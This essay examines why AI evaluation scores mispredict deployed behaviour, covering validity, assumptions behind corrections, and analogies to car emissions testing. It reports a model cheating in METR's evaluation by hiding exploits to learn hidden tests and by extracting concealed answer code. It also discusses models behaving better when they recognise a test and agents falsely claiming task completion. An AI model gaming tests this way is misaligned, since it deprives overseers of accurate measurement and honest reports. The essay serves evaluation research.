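# Interpreting gaps between AI evaluation results and behaviour in deployment

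## What an evaluation score claims about deployment

An AI evaluation tests an AI system under set conditions and produces a score or a rate. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed, shared set of tasks, so that different developers can run it on their models and compare the results. Developers, customers and regulators use evaluations to predict how a system will behave in deployment, meaning its use for real work, whether by the public or by the developer's own staff. Systems that do well in testing often do worse in deployment than predicted, and occasionally do better. The gap is the difference between what the evaluation led people to expect and what they then observe.

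Some gaps arise because the evaluation measures the right thing but is off by a stable amount, and correcting for that amount fixes the forecast. Others arise because an unquestioned assumption about how the test relates to use was false, and then no correction helps. Telling the two apart requires knowing what goes into a score and what else must be true for it to support a prediction.

### The parts of an evaluation

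Suppose an online retailer builds a customer-service assistant on a language model. Before launch, its engineers run the assistant on a set of test cases, and it resolves 90% of them. After launch, it resolves 40% of real customers' cases.

The first part of the retailer's evaluation is the system, which includes more than the model. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", the software that feeds it inputs, runs its tool calls and returns its results. Testing an agent means testing both together. The next parts are the inputs (the test cases) and the environment in which the system works on them, for instance a copy of the order database and a second language model that plays the customer.

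The grader is the person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as a success. It can check what the assistant wrote or what actually happened, which can differ. As the guide points out, an agent may say it has booked a flight when no reservation exists in the database. The guide's sample task, a refund for a frustrated customer, combines several checks. A program confirms that the refund went through and that the agent verified the customer's identity, and a language model judges whether the agent showed empathy.

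Finally, the score depends on how the results are summarised. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds on 75% of them will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). The same behaviour can therefore score 75% or 42%, depending on whether the evaluation counts single successes or three in a row.

Deployment can differ on every one of these points.

| Part | In the test | In deployment |
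|---|---|---|
| System | The version that the engineers set up for testing | The version running that day, with the tools and permissions it has there |
| Inputs | Cases that staff wrote or selected | Whatever customers type, including two problems in one message |
| Environment | Copied data and simulated customers | Real orders, slow payment systems, people who give up halfway |
| Grader | A program, or a model with a written rubric | The customer, or a count of those who write in again |
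| Score | An average over chosen cases and repeated trials | A rate over whatever traffic arrives, usually one attempt each |

### Three uses of a score

The least demanding use of an evaluation score is to rank systems. Suppose the retailer compares two assistants that score 90% and 80% in the test, and they then resolve 40% and 30% of live cases. The scores were poor predictions of the live resolution rates, but they ranked the assistants correctly. Benchmarks have a decent record at ranking. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, note that when a new training method improves benchmark results across several tasks, it tends to improve performance on new tasks too. But people now treat benchmark performance as a proxy for real-world usefulness, often without sufficient evidence, according to *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief based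 on that paper.

Treating the score as a forecast of how often a behaviour will occur is a stronger claim, because the rate itself has to be similar in deployment. Many evaluations are designed in ways that make them poor forecasts. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* explains that tests before release generally include prompts that developers chose for being difficult, severe or adversarial, partly to see how a model responds in situations that almost never occur in ordinary traffic. A 20% failure rate on such prompts is useful to know, but it doesn't estimate how often the model will fail in ordinary use.

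The third use is a judgement that a system is safe enough, or good enough, to release. This requires both a forecast and an assessment of how much harm the failures would do. If an assistant fails one time in ten, it matters whether it hands the customer to a human colleague or refunds the wrong person. Yet deployers "naturally assume" that an agent with a high benchmark score is ready for real use, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026). Regulators rely on scores as well. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review from the European Commission's research centre, expect benchmarks to be fundamental in deciding which general-purpose models the EU AI Act classes as posing systemic risk.

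### Five assumptions between the score and the forecast

Evaluators seldom write down the premises needed to infer "about 90% in use" from "90% in the test". The retailer's full reasoning would be as follows.

The assistant resolved 90% of the test cases.

1. (Same system) The assistant that customers use is the one that the engineers tested. A car review tells a buyer little if the manufacturer lent the reviewer a model with a bigger engine.
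2. (Representative inputs) The test cases resemble what customers send, in kind and in proportion. A restaurant that serves a critic well on a quiet Tuesday may fall apart on Saturday night.
3. (Valid grading) The grader counts as resolved what the retailer and its customers would count as resolved. A teacher who marks essays by their length gives the top marks to the wrong pupils.
4. (Same behaviour under test) The assistant acts in the test as it would act outside it. Drivers slow down for a speed camera and speed up again once they have passed it.
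5. (Coverage of the behaviours that matter) The test looked for everything that would change the retailer's mind about launching. A surveyor who never climbs up to the roof will not find the hole in it.

Therefore the assistant will resolve about 90% of live requests, and nothing else it does will come as a nasty surprise.

The last clause depends on the fifth premise. If no test case made it possible for the assistant to disclose one customer's address to another, it could be doing so in deployment even if the resolution rate is accurate.

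Even if all five premises were true, the forecast would have some sampling error, because a finite set of cases gives only an estimate. Statistical methods can quantify that error. In its report AI 800-3, NIST, the US standards institute, analysed results from 22 language models on three popular benchmarks and showed how an explicit statistical model can better quantify the uncertainty in accuracy estimates. But an error bar around 90% describes the precision of the estimate, and doesn't account for the possibility that the retailer's live assistant is a different version from the one tested.

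Practitioners know several of these premises well. In its guide, Anthropic calls it essential for the tested agent to work roughly as the production agent does. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), relies on test scenarios being realistic enough that a model's behaviour in them indicates how it would behave in similar deployment situations. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers should have to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations as part of any safety plan.

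Nor is the idea of unpacking a score into premises new. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, traced how researchers get from the question a user of a model has (how will this thing interact with its surroundings?) to the number that papers report (accuracy on a test set). They found six simplifying assumptions on the way. One treats all failures as equally bad. The last, which they call test data validity, is close to the retailer's second premise:

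$$P(\hat{y} = y) \approx P(\hat{y}' = y')$$

The left side is the probability that the model's prediction ŷ matches the truth y in real use, and the right side is the same probability on the test data. The paper's list is broader than the five above and includes, for example, whether the people who supplied the training data consented. Its observation that even careful evaluations tend to drop one assumption and keep the others also applies to the five. A robustness test, for example, may drop the assumption of test data validity but still treat every error as equivalent.

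There is a further catch, which Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, works out in detail. Suppose the retailer has two good studies. One shows that the underlying model answers written questions about refund policy correctly. The other shows that human staff catch most mistakes in draft replies. It's tempting to add them up and conclude that customers will get correct replies. But the second study may have used drafts from another system, with other kinds of mistakes in them, and then the first study's result was never an input to the second. Writing C₁ and C₂ for two inferences and Warr for "has enough evidence for the intended use", Reynolds puts it as

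$$Warr(C_1) \wedge Warr(C_2) \not\Rightarrow Warr(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

Having enough evidence for each step separately doesn't guarantee having enough for the two in sequence. The retailer would also have to show that the steps connect, for instance by repeating the second study with drafts from its own assistant. This gap is easy to miss because both studies use the same words, such as "the model" or "refund questions". Reynolds's real example comes from legal research. Vendors advertised tools as free of hallucinations (invented or false content), citing how they had built them, but a preregistered evaluation by Magesh and colleagues later found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

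### Construct validity and external validity

Psychologists faced these problems long before AI developers did, and two of their terms are now common in writing about evaluations. Construct validity is whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. External validity is whether a result holds in other settings and with other inputs.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, illustrate the first with GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems. Its makers want to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions. They are more cautious about treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning in general, because solving the problems also takes reading comprehension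 and arithmetic.

Validity belongs to a claim about a score, and the same score can support one claim but not another. Salaudeen and colleagues illustrate this with problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A system that solves them can probably also solve textbook linear algebra questions. The claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert goes much further beyond the result, so it needs correspondingly more evidence.

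Of the five assumptions, valid grading and coverage are mostly questions of construct validity, while the other three are mostly questions of external validity. But the same problem can fall under either, depending on what the evaluators claim to measure. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* gives the example of a token limit, a cap on how much text an agent may process during a task. A tight cap undermines construct validity if the evaluators claim to measure what the agent is capable of. If they claim to measure how it performs under that cap, the measurement is sound but may not carry over to a deployment with a different cap, which is a question of external validity.

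Bean and colleagues, a team led from Oxford, counted how often people who build benchmarks offer any grounds for their claims. From 46,114 articles published at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences from 2018 to 2024, they selected the 2,189 whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" along with "LLM" or "language model". A small language model narrowed these to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then checked those by hand, kept 445, and answered 21 questions about each, covering what the benchmark was meant to measure, what tasks it used, how it was scored, and what the authors concluded.

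Of the 445 articles, 53.4% presented some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, and fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The result most relevant to deployment is in the appendix, where reviewers were asked whether the authors had compared their results with results from a more realistic setting. Reviewers recorded "yes" 23 times and "no" 308 times, and another 119 entries were for benchmarks they considered realistic already.

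These numbers need some care, because a benchmark that lacks evidence of validity may still be valid. The coding also relied on judgement. On 46 papers that two people reviewed, agreement averaged 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out tests that companies release without peer review, which may be better or worse. Still, there is little sign that benchmarks have become much better validated since. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks and 53 models, reports that few if any benchmarks have gone through construct validation, so anyone who checks a new benchmark against an old one may be using a standard that is equally doubtful.

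### Two numbers and many explanations

Let R_B stand for performance in the evaluation (B for benchmark) and R_D for performance in deployment. The gap is

$$R_D - R_B$$

For the retailer, the gap is 0.40 − 0.90 = −0.50, a shortfall of 50 percentage points. A negative gap means the system did worse in deployment than in the test if the rate measures something good, but better if it measures misbehaviour. Real gaps can be as large as this invented one. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) cites a case in which language models achieved 95% in evaluation and 34% in deployment.

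The subtraction gives the size of the gap but not its cause. The following three explanations all fit the retailer's figures exactly.

In the first case, the test contained only simple requests. The assistant resolves 90% of simple requests, both in the test and in deployment, and 15% of complicated ones. Two thirds of live requests are complicated, so it resolves 40% of live requests overall (one third of 90% plus two thirds of 15%).

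In the second case, the requests and the assistant's behaviour are the same in the test and in live use. The test grader passed any conversation in which the assistant announced a refund, which happened in 90 of 100 conversations. In live use, the retailer counts only refunds that arrive, which happens in 40 of 100 conversations. By that standard, the assistant would also have scored 40% in the test.

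In the third case, the grading and requests match those in the test, but the deployed assistant lacks the permission to issue refunds that it had in the test. Without it, the assistant can't resolve 50 of every 100 requests that come in, all of which it could have resolved in the test.

The retailer would have to write new test cases in the first story, replace the grader in the second and change a setting in the third. The scores of 90 and 40 alone give no reason to prefer one story over another, and real cases can mix several causes. Anthropic's guide reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published computational results. A researcher then found that the grader was rejecting "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", and that some task descriptions were ambiguous. After the team fixed the bugs and moved the model to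 a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%. The guide doesn't break down how much of the 53-point rise came from the grading and how much from the harness, and readers can't work this out from the two scores alone.

A record of earlier launches would help the retailer more than further study of the two rates. If the same test had overshot by about 50 points for each of the last six versions of the assistant, the engineers might reasonably subtract 50 from the next score. With only one launch behind them, they can't know whether the next gap will be 50 points or five.

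## Miscalibrated measures and failed assumptions

Suppose the retailer does have such a record, in which six versions scored between 88% and 92% in evaluation and each did about 50 points worse in deployment. A seventh version now scores 91%. Whether the retailer should predict 41% in deployment and hire support staff on that basis depends on the kind of gap.

Let s be an evaluation score and d the deployed rate that follows it. From past pairs of s and d, an evaluator can estimate a function g that turns a score into a forecast:

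$$\hat{d} = g(s)$$

For the retailer, g(s) = s − 0.50. The gap is a miscalibration if the function that fits past cases is no less accurate when it forecasts for new models, periods and uses. The gap comes from a failed assumption if the function is no longer justified because a condition it depended on has changed.

The size of a gap doesn't show whether a measure is miscalibrated or an assumption has failed. A steady gap of 50 points is a miscalibration, while a gap of two points can come from a failed assumption. Even a gap of zero can result from two errors that cancel out, if the test cases are too easy and the grader is too strict by the same amount. Fixing only the grader would then make a gap appear.

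A function can also give the right answer when there is no longer good reason to trust it. Suppose the seventh version goes live without permission to issue refunds, in a month when customers happen to send easier requests. It might still resolve the predicted 41%, but the engineers would have no reason to expect the same next month.

Some of the retailer's assumptions, read strictly, were false from the start. Its test cases were easier than live requests for all six versions, so they were never representative. The correction still worked because it only requires the test cases to differ from live requests in the same way as before. Likewise, a grader that wrongly passes ten answers in every hundred doesn't harm a corrected forecast if that rate stays the same. A correction fails when test and use differ in a way that the past record doesn't contain.

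Even a stable gap supports a correction only within the range of past scores. All six past scores were close to 90%, so subtracting 50 points and multiplying by four ninths fit the record about equally well. If the next version scores 60%, subtracting gives a forecast of 10% and multiplying gives 27%.

Miscalibration here means a fault in an evaluation's forecasts. In AI research, "calibration" can also refer to a model's confidence in its own answers. A model is well calibrated in that sense if, for example, it is right on 80% of the answers to which it attaches 80% confidence. The assistant's stated confidence could match its success rate perfectly even though the retailer's test overshot by 50 points.

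### The argument for correcting a score

"We know the error, so we can correct for it" is an argument with missing premises. Filled in, the retailer's version goes like this.

The test overshot by about 50 points for each of the last six versions.

1. (Accurate record) The retailer measured that overshoot accurately.
2. (Persistence) Whatever caused the overshoot is still at work, and as strongly as before.
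3. (Shared cause) The same cause affects the seventh version, and no new cause does.

Therefore the seventh version, which scored 91%, will resolve about 41% of live cases.

This argument holds when its premises are true. Someone whose kitchen clock runs five minutes fast can catch every train, as long as nobody else resets it.

The retailer can check the first premise by reviewing its records. The other two concern a launch that hasn't happened, and six stable gaps support them only to the extent that the seventh launch resembles the earlier ones. Each of the five assumptions behind a score can fail in a way that defeats one of these premises.

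| Assumption that fails | Premise it defeats | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Same system | Shared cause | The seventh version goes live without permission to issue refunds |
| Representative inputs | Persistence | A postal strike doubles the share of complicated requests |
| Valid grading | Accurate record | The live count included customers who gave up as resolved cases, so the true overshoot was more than 50 points |
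| Same behaviour under test | Shared cause | The seventh version, unlike the first six, recognises simulated customers and treats them better |
| Coverage of the behaviours that matter | Accurate record | Nobody ever counted leaked addresses, so there is no past error to apply |

These pairings aren't fixed. A grading failure breaks the assumption of persistence instead if the new version writes more convincing announcements of refunds that never arrive, because the old grader will then pass more bad conversations than before. A change in behaviour under test can also make the record inaccurate. If the retailer measured its past errors in a trial run that the assistant could recognise as a trial, the record doesn't show errors about deployment.

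### Fuel consumption and Volkswagen's software

Carmakers and their regulators have a longer record of dealing with both kinds of gap than anyone in AI. In the EU, a car's official fuel consumption and CO₂ emissions come from a standard laboratory test. According to the European Environment Agency, the test's designers meant it to represent real driving and to give comparable results for different vehicles. Real drivers run the air conditioning, carry luggage and hurry, so most cars use more fuel on the road than in the test.

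The ICCT (International Council on Clean Transportation), a research organisation, has tracked the difference using consumption figures that drivers report online. A new test procedure arrived in 2017, and in 2018 it brought the gap down from 33% to 8%. Then the gap began to grow again. Official values fell by about 7.3% between 2018 and 2022, but consumption on the road fell by only 2.3%. Starting from 8%, that implies a gap of about 14% by 2022:

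$$1.08 \times \frac{1 - 0.023}{1 - 0.073} \approx 1.14$$

For a car with an official figure of 5.0 litres per 100 km, a buyer in 2022 who added the 8% gap from four years earlier would have expected 5.4 litres, when the average for such cars was about 5.7. That error is tolerable, and newer data would have removed it. A buyer in 2018 who applied the old test's 33% gap to a figure from the new test would have expected almost 6.7 litres, when the average was 5.4. This error was much larger because the correction was for a different test, not because the cars or drivers had changed.

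The ordinary gap is therefore a miscalibration with some drift, and European institutions treat it as one. Since 2021, new cars have had to record their fuel use on the road, and EU law requires the Commission to monitor the data so that the laboratory values stay representative. Clean Energy Wire (2024) reported that the ICCT wants the EU to go further and adopt a correction mechanism. The ICCT's *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (2026) draws on the on-board records of about 8 million cars. Laboratory figures can also be reliable guides for buyers. In a 2017 press release, reproduced in Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*, the ICCT judged that the values given to US consumers were a very accurate guide to average consumption.

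Volkswagen's diesel cars are the other kind of case, with a different pollutant, nitrogen oxides, and a different cause. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes how the company installed software that detected an emissions test and turned on the full emissions controls only during the test. The cars met the standard in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount in normal driving. A Congressional Research Service note by Yacobucci (2015) gives a range of 10 to 40 times the standard and puts the number of vehicles at nearly half a million.

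Suppose a regulator knew from other manufacturers' diesels that emissions on the road are about twice the laboratory value (an invented figure). For a Volkswagen that just met the standard in the laboratory, doubling the laboratory value would have underestimated road emissions by a factor of between 5 and 20. This could have happened even if the regulator's record was flawless and the usual causes of the gap were still present. The third premise was false because the Volkswagen had an additional cause that the other cars didn't.

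Repeating the test would have made the regulator more confident in a misleading result, because each run would have agreed with the last. According to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had run and the air pressure. Those inputs closely matched the official test procedure. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that regulators found the software only after West Virginia University researchers, working with the ICCT, raised questions in 2014 about emissions in actual use.

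Plug-in hybrids, which can run on a battery or an engine, emit on average five times as much CO₂ as their official values, and the gap is widening, according to an ICCT study covered by newmobility.news (2026). To calculate the official values, regulators have to assume what share of the distance owners drive on electricity. They assume a larger share for cars with a longer electric range, whether or not the owners plug them in. Ariadne (2025), a German research project on the energy transition, considers even the assumption in force in 2025 too optimistic. Between registration years 2021 and 2023, the official consumption of petrol plug-in hybrids fell from 1.7 to 1.25 litres per 100 km, while their consumption on the road rose slightly to about 6 litres.

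A correction from 2021 would have multiplied the official figure by about 3.5. For 2023 this gives 4.4 litres, more than a quarter too low. A forecaster would have done better to ignore the official figure and write down 6 every year. By the letter of the definition, that too is a correction that holds, with g a constant. But a constant g makes no use of the score, so the forecast would be just as good if nobody had run the test. (These are averages for each year. Within a year, a car with a lower official figure may still use less fuel than its neighbour.)

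### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

An AI case from June 2026 is even harder to settle, because it has no equivalent of a road measurement. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI agents can do by themselves, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a skilled person, that the model completes half the time.

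GPT-5.6 Sol cheated during METR's evaluation. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, to do better without solving the task as intended. On one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. On another, it extracted concealed source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. Its estimate for the model depended on how it treated the attempts that involved cheating.

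| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given; far beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the spread to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 pounds for the same person in boots.

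METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, and I think the argument for correction shows why. For a model that rarely cheats, the three scoring rules give similar results, so evaluators can pick one and stick to it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of rule changes the result by a factor of more than 20. Evaluators can't rely on experience with earlier models to choose a figure, because the earlier figures didn't depend so heavily on the rule. More runs of the same tasks wouldn't help much either, since the rules measure different things: what the model achieves without cheating, what it achieves on the attempts where it doesn't cheat, and what it achieves by any means.

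Even the standard rule can err in both directions. Any cheating that METR failed to detect counts as a success, which would make the 11.3-hour estimate too high. The model may also have cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly, and counting those as failures would make the estimate too low.

The definitions above don't quite fit this case, because a time horizon isn't a deployed rate. But anyone who uses time horizons to predict how useful a model will be at work needs a function from one to the other, and that function would come from models that cheated less. Until someone checks it on a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, there is no basis for applying it to such a model. It makes sense to treat the gap as a failed assumption, as METR in effect did. METR used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of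 the art on software and research tasks.

That fallback is reasonable but not very strong. The other scores came from OpenAI, and a model that cheats on METR's tasks may cheat on other people's. The trend doesn't depend on this model's behaviour, so it can't show whether the model departs from it. METR's non-disclosure agreement required OpenAI to approve the post, though METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions.

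### Failed assumptions produce numbers too

A sceptic might say that miscalibrated measures and failed assumptions differ only in degree, because every failed assumption shifts the result by some amount, and evaluators can correct for that amount if they can measure it.

They often can measure it. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* does so for the fall from 95% to 34% mentioned earlier, which comes from a trial where people used language models to identify medical conditions. The benchmark consisted of single questions that doctors had written. With questions that patients had written, accuracy fell to 83%. Back-and-forth conversation brought it down to 64%. The paper attributes the remaining 30 points to what it calls outcome assumptions, for instance that users will do what the model advises. As a formula, the gap is a sum of contributions, one for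 each assumption a:

$$R_D - R_B \approx \sum_a \Gamma_a$$

Who wrote the question accounts for 12 points, the conversation for 19 and everything else for 30. Why not subtract the total of 61 from the next score?

The same trial also tested whether the models and their users could choose the right course of action, such as self-care or a trip to hospital. Benchmark accuracy on that task was 56%. Subtracting 61 points gives a forecast of minus 5%, and scaling the score down in proportion gives 20%, but the actual figure was 44%. The correction didn't carry over from one question to the other, even though the setting and the broken assumptions were the same.

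The individual contributions are also fragile because they depend on the order in which the analyst drops the assumptions. Dropping the conversation assumption first might have attributed 25 points to it and only 6 to who wrote the question (my numbers, for illustration), with the same total of 31. The paper acknowledges this and presents the decomposition as a rough ranking of which assumptions most need testing. It also warns that its figures may not generalise.

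Stability is a matter of degree. The fuel gap drifted from 8% to about 14% in four years, and whether that is stable enough depends on how accurate a forecast the buyer needs. The classification can also change with new evidence. Once engineers had measured a particular Volkswagen model on the road, they could have predicted the emissions of another car of that model, provided nobody updated its software.

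Miscalibrated measures and failed assumptions still differ in whether past errors can predict future ones. If the retailer's six overshoots ranged from 47 to 53 points and the gap is a miscalibration, the next overshoot should fall in or near that range, and the engineers can attach a valid margin of error to their 41%. If an assumption has failed, a margin of three points either way would be meaningless, because the old range no longer limits the new error.

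### A failed prediction has many possible causes

The other objection is that nobody can tell which assumption failed. It is an instance of the Duhem-Quine problem, which takes its name from the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. A hypothesis yields a prediction only with the help of others, for instance that the instruments work and that nothing interfered. When the prediction turns out wrong, logic says only that something in the bundle is false. Write A₁ to A₅ for the five assumptions, M for "the measurement of the deployed rate is accurate" and P for the predicted rate. Given the test score,

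$$(A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_5 \wedge M) \Rightarrow P$$

and so, if P is false,

$$\neg A_1 \vee \dots \vee \neg A_5 \vee \neg M$$

At least one of the six is false, and the failed prediction doesn't say which.

Psychologists faced this problem when they tried to validate personality tests. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that "any link in the chain may be wrong". They listed three possible explanations for a failed prediction: the test may not measure what its makers think it does, the theory behind the prediction may be mistaken, or the experiment may have been a poor test of it.

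Cronbach and Meehl argued that when two measures disagree, the choice of which to doubt isn't arbitrary, because one may have much more independent support than the other. Binet's intelligence scale first won acceptance because children's scores agreed with their teachers' opinions. Decades later, they wrote, psychologists would trust a child's score of 135 even if three teachers complained of his stupidity, and would ask what had distorted the teachers' judgement. By then, the test had enough support of its own to be trusted over teachers' opinions. Where neither measure has such support, Cronbach and Meehl advised against relying on the connection between them until one is better supported.

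The objection matters less for the retailer than it seems. Suppose the seventh version resolves 20% of live cases instead of 41%. If the engineers have ruled out bad luck and a faulty count, they already know enough to stop subtracting 50, even if they haven't found the false premise. They still need to find it to repair the evaluation.

A more practical danger is that the engineers will explain the failure away. With seven launches on record, they can always find a new function that fits all seven, perhaps by adding a term for the postal strike. Cronbach and Meehl held that any rescoring or reinterpretation of a test needs validation on fresh data. If the engineers design a function to fit the seventh launch, the evidence for it has to come from the eighth or later.

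### Testing the links separately

The way around the Duhem-Quine problem is to gather evidence about individual links in the chain of reasoning, without waiting for the whole chain to fail. *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (Kane, 1990) builds a method on this idea. The evaluator first writes out the interpretive argument, which is all the inferences and assumptions that lead from a score to a conclusion or decision. The evaluator then builds a validity argument, which is the case for believing the interpretive argument, and spends most effort on the interpretive argument's most doubtful parts.

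Kane's example is a college that uses an algebra test to place students in either calculus or a remedial algebra course. The obvious assumptions are that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the right algebra reliably, and that the cutoff is in the right place. But the policy also assumes that the remedial course works. If the course teaches nothing, the placement system fails even if every score is accurate, and research on the test would not reveal why. Kane thought that flaws in such arguments usually lie in doubtful assumptions, and that unstated ones are especially troublesome.

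Kane also distinguished two kinds of inference. Generalisation goes from one performance to similar ones, such as the same test on another day with another examiner. Extrapolation goes to behaviour of a different sort, such as using algebra in a calculus class. Kane admitted that the line between them isn't sharp, but the distinction explains why error bars offer so little protection against failed assumptions. Error bars cover only generalisation, so they don't account for failures of extrapolation like the one in the Volkswagen case.

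A correction such as "subtract 50" needs its own argument because it is a new interpretation of the score. *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) quotes the US testing standards, which call for evidence and theory to support each interpretation and its proposed use. Evidence that the same correction worked for another retailer wouldn't be enough.

Psychologists sort much of the evidence about individual links into convergent validity, where different measures of the same thing agree, and discriminant validity, where a measure doesn't agree with measures of other things. In an example from Cronbach and Meehl that predates these terms, scores on an invented test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. If its scores also correlate at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and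 at 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness, this agreement suggests that the test measures anxiety. If the scores barely correlate with social class or career aims, ambition becomes an unlikely explanation.

Cronbach and Meehl thought that such evidence could rarely yield a single number for a test's validity, but that it could set bounds. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which has nothing to do with creativity as the researchers define it. Then at least 16% (0.40²) of the reliable variation in its scores is irrelevant. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that does call for creativity, roughly 36% or more is relevant. The relevant share is therefore between 36% and 84%, a wide range but much more informative than just calling the test "valid".

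*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford thesis that appeared online in February 2026, applies this kind of analysis to language models. Larger models do better on almost everything, so scores on benchmarks of quite different abilities rise and fall together. Agreement between two benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that they measure the same ability. When Kearns applies standard latent factor models, which explain many scores by a few hidden quantities, to a public leaderboard, they tend to find one dominant factor that appears to be mostly a proxy for model size. Two "reasoning" benchmarks might agree only because both track the size of the models.

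Kearns's alternative assumes that a model's size influences its capabilities, which in turn influence its scores, with some measurement error. It fits the data better than the latent factor models on measures that penalise complexity. It also predicts results on unseen benchmarks more accurately than the rival approach based on scaling laws (formulas that relate performance to size).

That is a test on fresh data, but the fresh data are also benchmark scores. The thesis suggests that, by the law of large numbers, many imperfect benchmarks together can give a better estimate than any one of them. Averaging reduces errors that are independent across benchmarks, such as wrong answers in one mathematics test's answer key. But if a model recognises every benchmark as a test and behaves better as a result, averaging 40 of them leaves that error as large as it was with one.

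## Checking that the gap is real

Evaluators compare a score with a measurement of deployed behaviour, called the reference measure. This measurement can also be wrong. For example, the retailer's deployed rate is wrong if the retailer counts customers who gave up as resolved cases. Engineers may then spend weeks repairing an evaluation that worked.

Even a careful reference measure covers only part of deployment. To check the forecasts in *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from its own employees, enterprise customers and other companies' software. A gap that existed only among enterprise customers would not have appeared in those figures.

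Before looking for a false assumption, an evaluator should check whether chance, grading errors or selection could have produced the gap. Selection means that the people or conversations in the data differ from the missing ones.

### Chance

Suppose the retailer's engineers run 10,000 test conversations to see whether the assistant ever discloses a customer's address, and it never does. After launch, they find that it does so in 20 of every 100,000 conversations. The test seems to have missed something.

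If the true rate is p and the n test runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, 10,000 runs without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 30 failures per 100,000, so a deployed rate of 20 per 100,000 is consistent with the test result. At that rate, about one in seven tests of this size would find no failures. The engineers would have needed about 15,000 runs without a failure before the two results conflicted.

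The bound is too optimistic if the runs aren't independent. If the engineers wrote 100 scenarios and ran each one 100 times, and the outcome depends mostly on the scenario, the effective sample is closer to 100 runs than 10,000, and the bound is closer to 3% than 0.03%. Even huge samples are likely to miss very rare failures. OpenAI's paper gives the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing it.

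Ordinary success rates are easier to check. If an assistant resolves 90 of 100 test cases, the 95% interval for its success rate is roughly 84% to 96%. A live rate of 86% is therefore no evidence of a gap, but 40% is far too low to be explained by chance. An evaluator who makes many comparisons should still expect some false alarms. OpenAI forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for its model GPT-5.4. If 20 such forecasts were independent and each had a valid 95% interval, there would be a 64% chance that at least one deployed rate fell outside its interval.

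The choice of week matters too. Suppose the retailer's live rate moves between 34% and 46% over a few months, as sales and delivery problems come and go. A new version that launches in a good week will seem better than the old one even if it is identical. In OpenAI's data, the median variation within one deployment was larger than the median change between successive models, though changes to the models' instructions may explain some of that variation. A larger sample from the same week wouldn't help, because it would only make the estimate for that week more precise.

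### Grading errors

Nobody can read every live conversation, so a program or a model usually has to do the grading. Suppose the retailer uses a language model to flag conversations in which the assistant misled a customer. The grader catches 90% of true cases (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 99.9% of clean conversations (its specificity), so it wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones. It flags 150 conversations per 100,000. How many customers did the assistant mislead?

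Let p be the true rate, q the rate of flags, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Flags come from true cases that the grader catches and from clean conversations that it gets wrong:

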